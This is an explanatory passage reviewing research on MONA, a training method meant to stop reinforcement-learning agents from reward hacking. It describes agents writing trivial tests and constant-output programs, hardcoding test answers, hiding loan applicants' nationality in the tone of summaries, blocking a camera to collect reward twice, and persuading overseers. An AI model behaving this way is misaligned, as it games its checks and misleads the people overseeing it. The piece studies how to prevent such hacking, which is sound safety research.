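### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues built this situation with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem. A fixed copy of the model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct. The trained model then wrote a program and received a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program's reward, as in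 the third row of the table above.

The researchers trained Gemini ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted toward the reward for writing the tests. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for improvement.

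After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but their tests had started to differ. In one problem, the agents had to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences.

After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten tests asked for the sorted version of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the agent then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

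The overseer in this experiment was less helpful than the one in the invented example. It ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, so ten copies of a correct trivial test could get full marks. MONA therefore removed the incentive to write trivial tests but didn't reward thorough ones, and the variety in the tests probably came from what the model already tended to write. The result is more impressive in one way, because a crude overseer was enough. But training would have given a model that tended to write trivial tests from the start little incentive to change.

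The penalty for long programs also matters. It was between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical answers, while passing every test earned only 1. Trivial tests were therefore attractive both because they were easy to pass and because they allowed a very short program. The same penalty discouraged a single-step hack that MONA can't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues report that the agent sometimes wrote a long series of if-else statements that returned the expected answer to each test, but that this made the program too long to be worthwhile. With a smaller penalty, the comparison might have looked less favorable to MONA.

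Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two other settings, and in both it prevented the behavior that ordinary training produced. Ordinary training taught a model to hide loan applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries, and taught an agent in a grid game called Camera Dropbox to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice.

The Camera Dropbox result mostly supports using a trusted finisher. The approval came from the values of a policy that does the task as intended, and blocking the camera, like taking the permission, increases reward only if the agent exploits it later. In a further test, MONA also trained the hack out of an agent that always used it at the start, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

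All three settings were designed to make hacking easy to produce and observe. They show that the mechanism works, but not how often real training would lead to such hacks.

### The overseer still imagines who acts next

An overseer who judges whether an action will be useful has to imagine somebody using it, so approval doesn't remove the question of who acts afterward. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

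| How the overseer decides | Who acts afterward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Overseer, imagined | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Agent, imagined | Misses uses the overseer can't foresee |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Either, as forecast | The forecast may quietly count on a hack |
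| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | Overseer, observed | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish in a simulator | Agent, simulated | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish for real and uses the reward | Agent, observed | Same as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments with language models.

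The choice of policy can determine whether the overseer approves of a step, even when the reward has no flaw. In the patch-testing example, an expert overseer who could repair a fault whenever it surfaced would disapprove of a test that the learner needs. An overseer who assumed that an unskilled learner would never get better at repairs would also disapprove. One who expected practice to help would approve, so the learner would keep testing and would learn to repair faults from the repair step's own reward.

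Approval can therefore protect a useful check while the learner is still bad at using it, but it can also keep rewarding a useless check. In the visual search experiments, CARE discouraged second looks that didn't change the outcome, whereas an overseer who likes careful work may approve of every look. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a required tool without really using its output. If the overseer notices that the next step ignores a test result, they could withhold approval from that step.

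### What the overseer can't foresee

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second Go game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, and under MONA the eventual win would not have offset that disapproval.

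The same could happen to an unusual check. Suppose a coding agent would find more faults by comparing its program with a slow but reliable one on thousands of random inputs than by running ordinary tests. If the overseer doesn't see the point of the comparison and gives it an approval of 0.3, but gives the ordinary tests 0.9, MONA trains the agent to prefer the ordinary tests, however many faults the comparison would have caught.

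The agent can learn actions its overseer would not have thought of, because recognizing a good action is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected later reward under an expert policy, MONA produces a policy that does at least as well as the expert. MONA's target is then the expert's Q-value, which AggreVaTe also uses.

But the theorem is about the measured reward, which is flawed. In the test-writing example, approval calculated from the trusted programmer's payments would be 0.90 for thorough tests and 1.00 for trivial ones, so MONA would teach the agent to write trivial tests. The theorem shows that MONA needn't reduce performance much, but the safety benefit requires approval to differ from the measured reward wherever that reward is wrong.

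A compromise is to count the learner's own rewards for a few more steps before approval takes over. In Camera Dropbox, agents with a longer horizon solved the task more often, but when the horizon was long enough, they also learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons stayed safe. Designers of a real system won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

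The MONA paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems. It suggests first improving monitoring and fixing hacks as they appear, and it presents MONA as preparation for agents whose hacks people can no longer detect.

### When approval depends on results

The obvious way to get approval with little overseer effort is to train a model on the outcomes of past runs. In the test-writing example, thorough tests lead to reward 60% of the time and trivial ones always do, so the model's approval would approach 0.60 and 1.00, and the contrast would again be −0.40.

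For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out step scores that depend on observed consequences, citing *Math-Shepherd*, with its fixed completer, as an example to avoid. Their loan experiment supports the rule. Normally the agent summarized a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. In this test, a frozen model decided instead, and the reward for its decision served as approval for the summary. The agent learned to write more negative summaries for some nationalities. The frozen model had learned nothing about this scheme, but it responded to the tone, so nationality again affected the decisions.

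So a frozen finisher can complete a hack without detecting it. In a separate analysis of ordinary training, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model throughout the run. Early on, the frozen model earned nearly as much reward from them as the agent did, so the hack worked on any reader. Later the agent earned clearly more, because it had learned to decode its own hints. A trusted finisher would remove the credit for this private code, but the gloomy tone would still earn credit.

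One comment on the blog post describes a similar idea, in which a strong model writes the next reasoning step, a frozen weaker model finishes the reasoning, and the strong model trains on the result. This should favor steps the weaker model can follow, and it ties the score to real outcomes. But the commenter warns that the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a multi-step hack, which is what happened in the loan experiment.

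Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval from a trained model. Two classifiers estimated how likely a step was to belong to intended behavior and to hacking, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. These are the main results:

| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
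| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to hack it. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. The classifiers also needed examples labeled as hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognize hacks.

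Heath took the figures in the other two rows from result files that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they aren't an independent replication either. Heath's own rerun was a simpler version of the experiment without neural networks.

### Can the agent fool its overseer?

A commenter on the blog post asked whether a computer-using agent trained this way would learn actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. The reply was that an overseer who sees the whole history can correct most mistakes at the next step. If the agent clicks the wrong link while booking a restaurant table, the overseer can approve of going back. Another suggestion in the reply was to show the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This relaxes the rule against observed consequences by only one step.

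That answer is convincing for a weak agent, but less so for one that can persuade its overseer, since MONA rewards persuasion that works within a single step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge this, and also that an agent might plan ahead for reasons of its own. Myopic training removes the reward for setting up a later hack, but a model that has learned elsewhere to pursue long-term goals could still set one up.

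Another commenter asked for a comparison with letting the overseer choose the actions. If the overseer could do the task as well as the trained agent, there would be little reason to train the agent. In the loan task, the agent and its overseer were the same model, and training raised the agent's true score, so MONA did add something. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the test-writing result doesn't show this, because only the agent had been told to program badly and the overseer may have been the better programmer throughout.

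They also wrote in early 2025 that there was little serious reward hacking, and hence little need for MONA. Serious reward hacking has since become more common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AIs as routinely hardcoding answers to test cases, training on test data and downplaying problems to score well. Flawed rewards are therefore a more pressing concern, but this doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for MONA. An agent can hardcode the answers in a single step, and if that step earns the reward immediately, MONA reinforces it just as ordinary training does.
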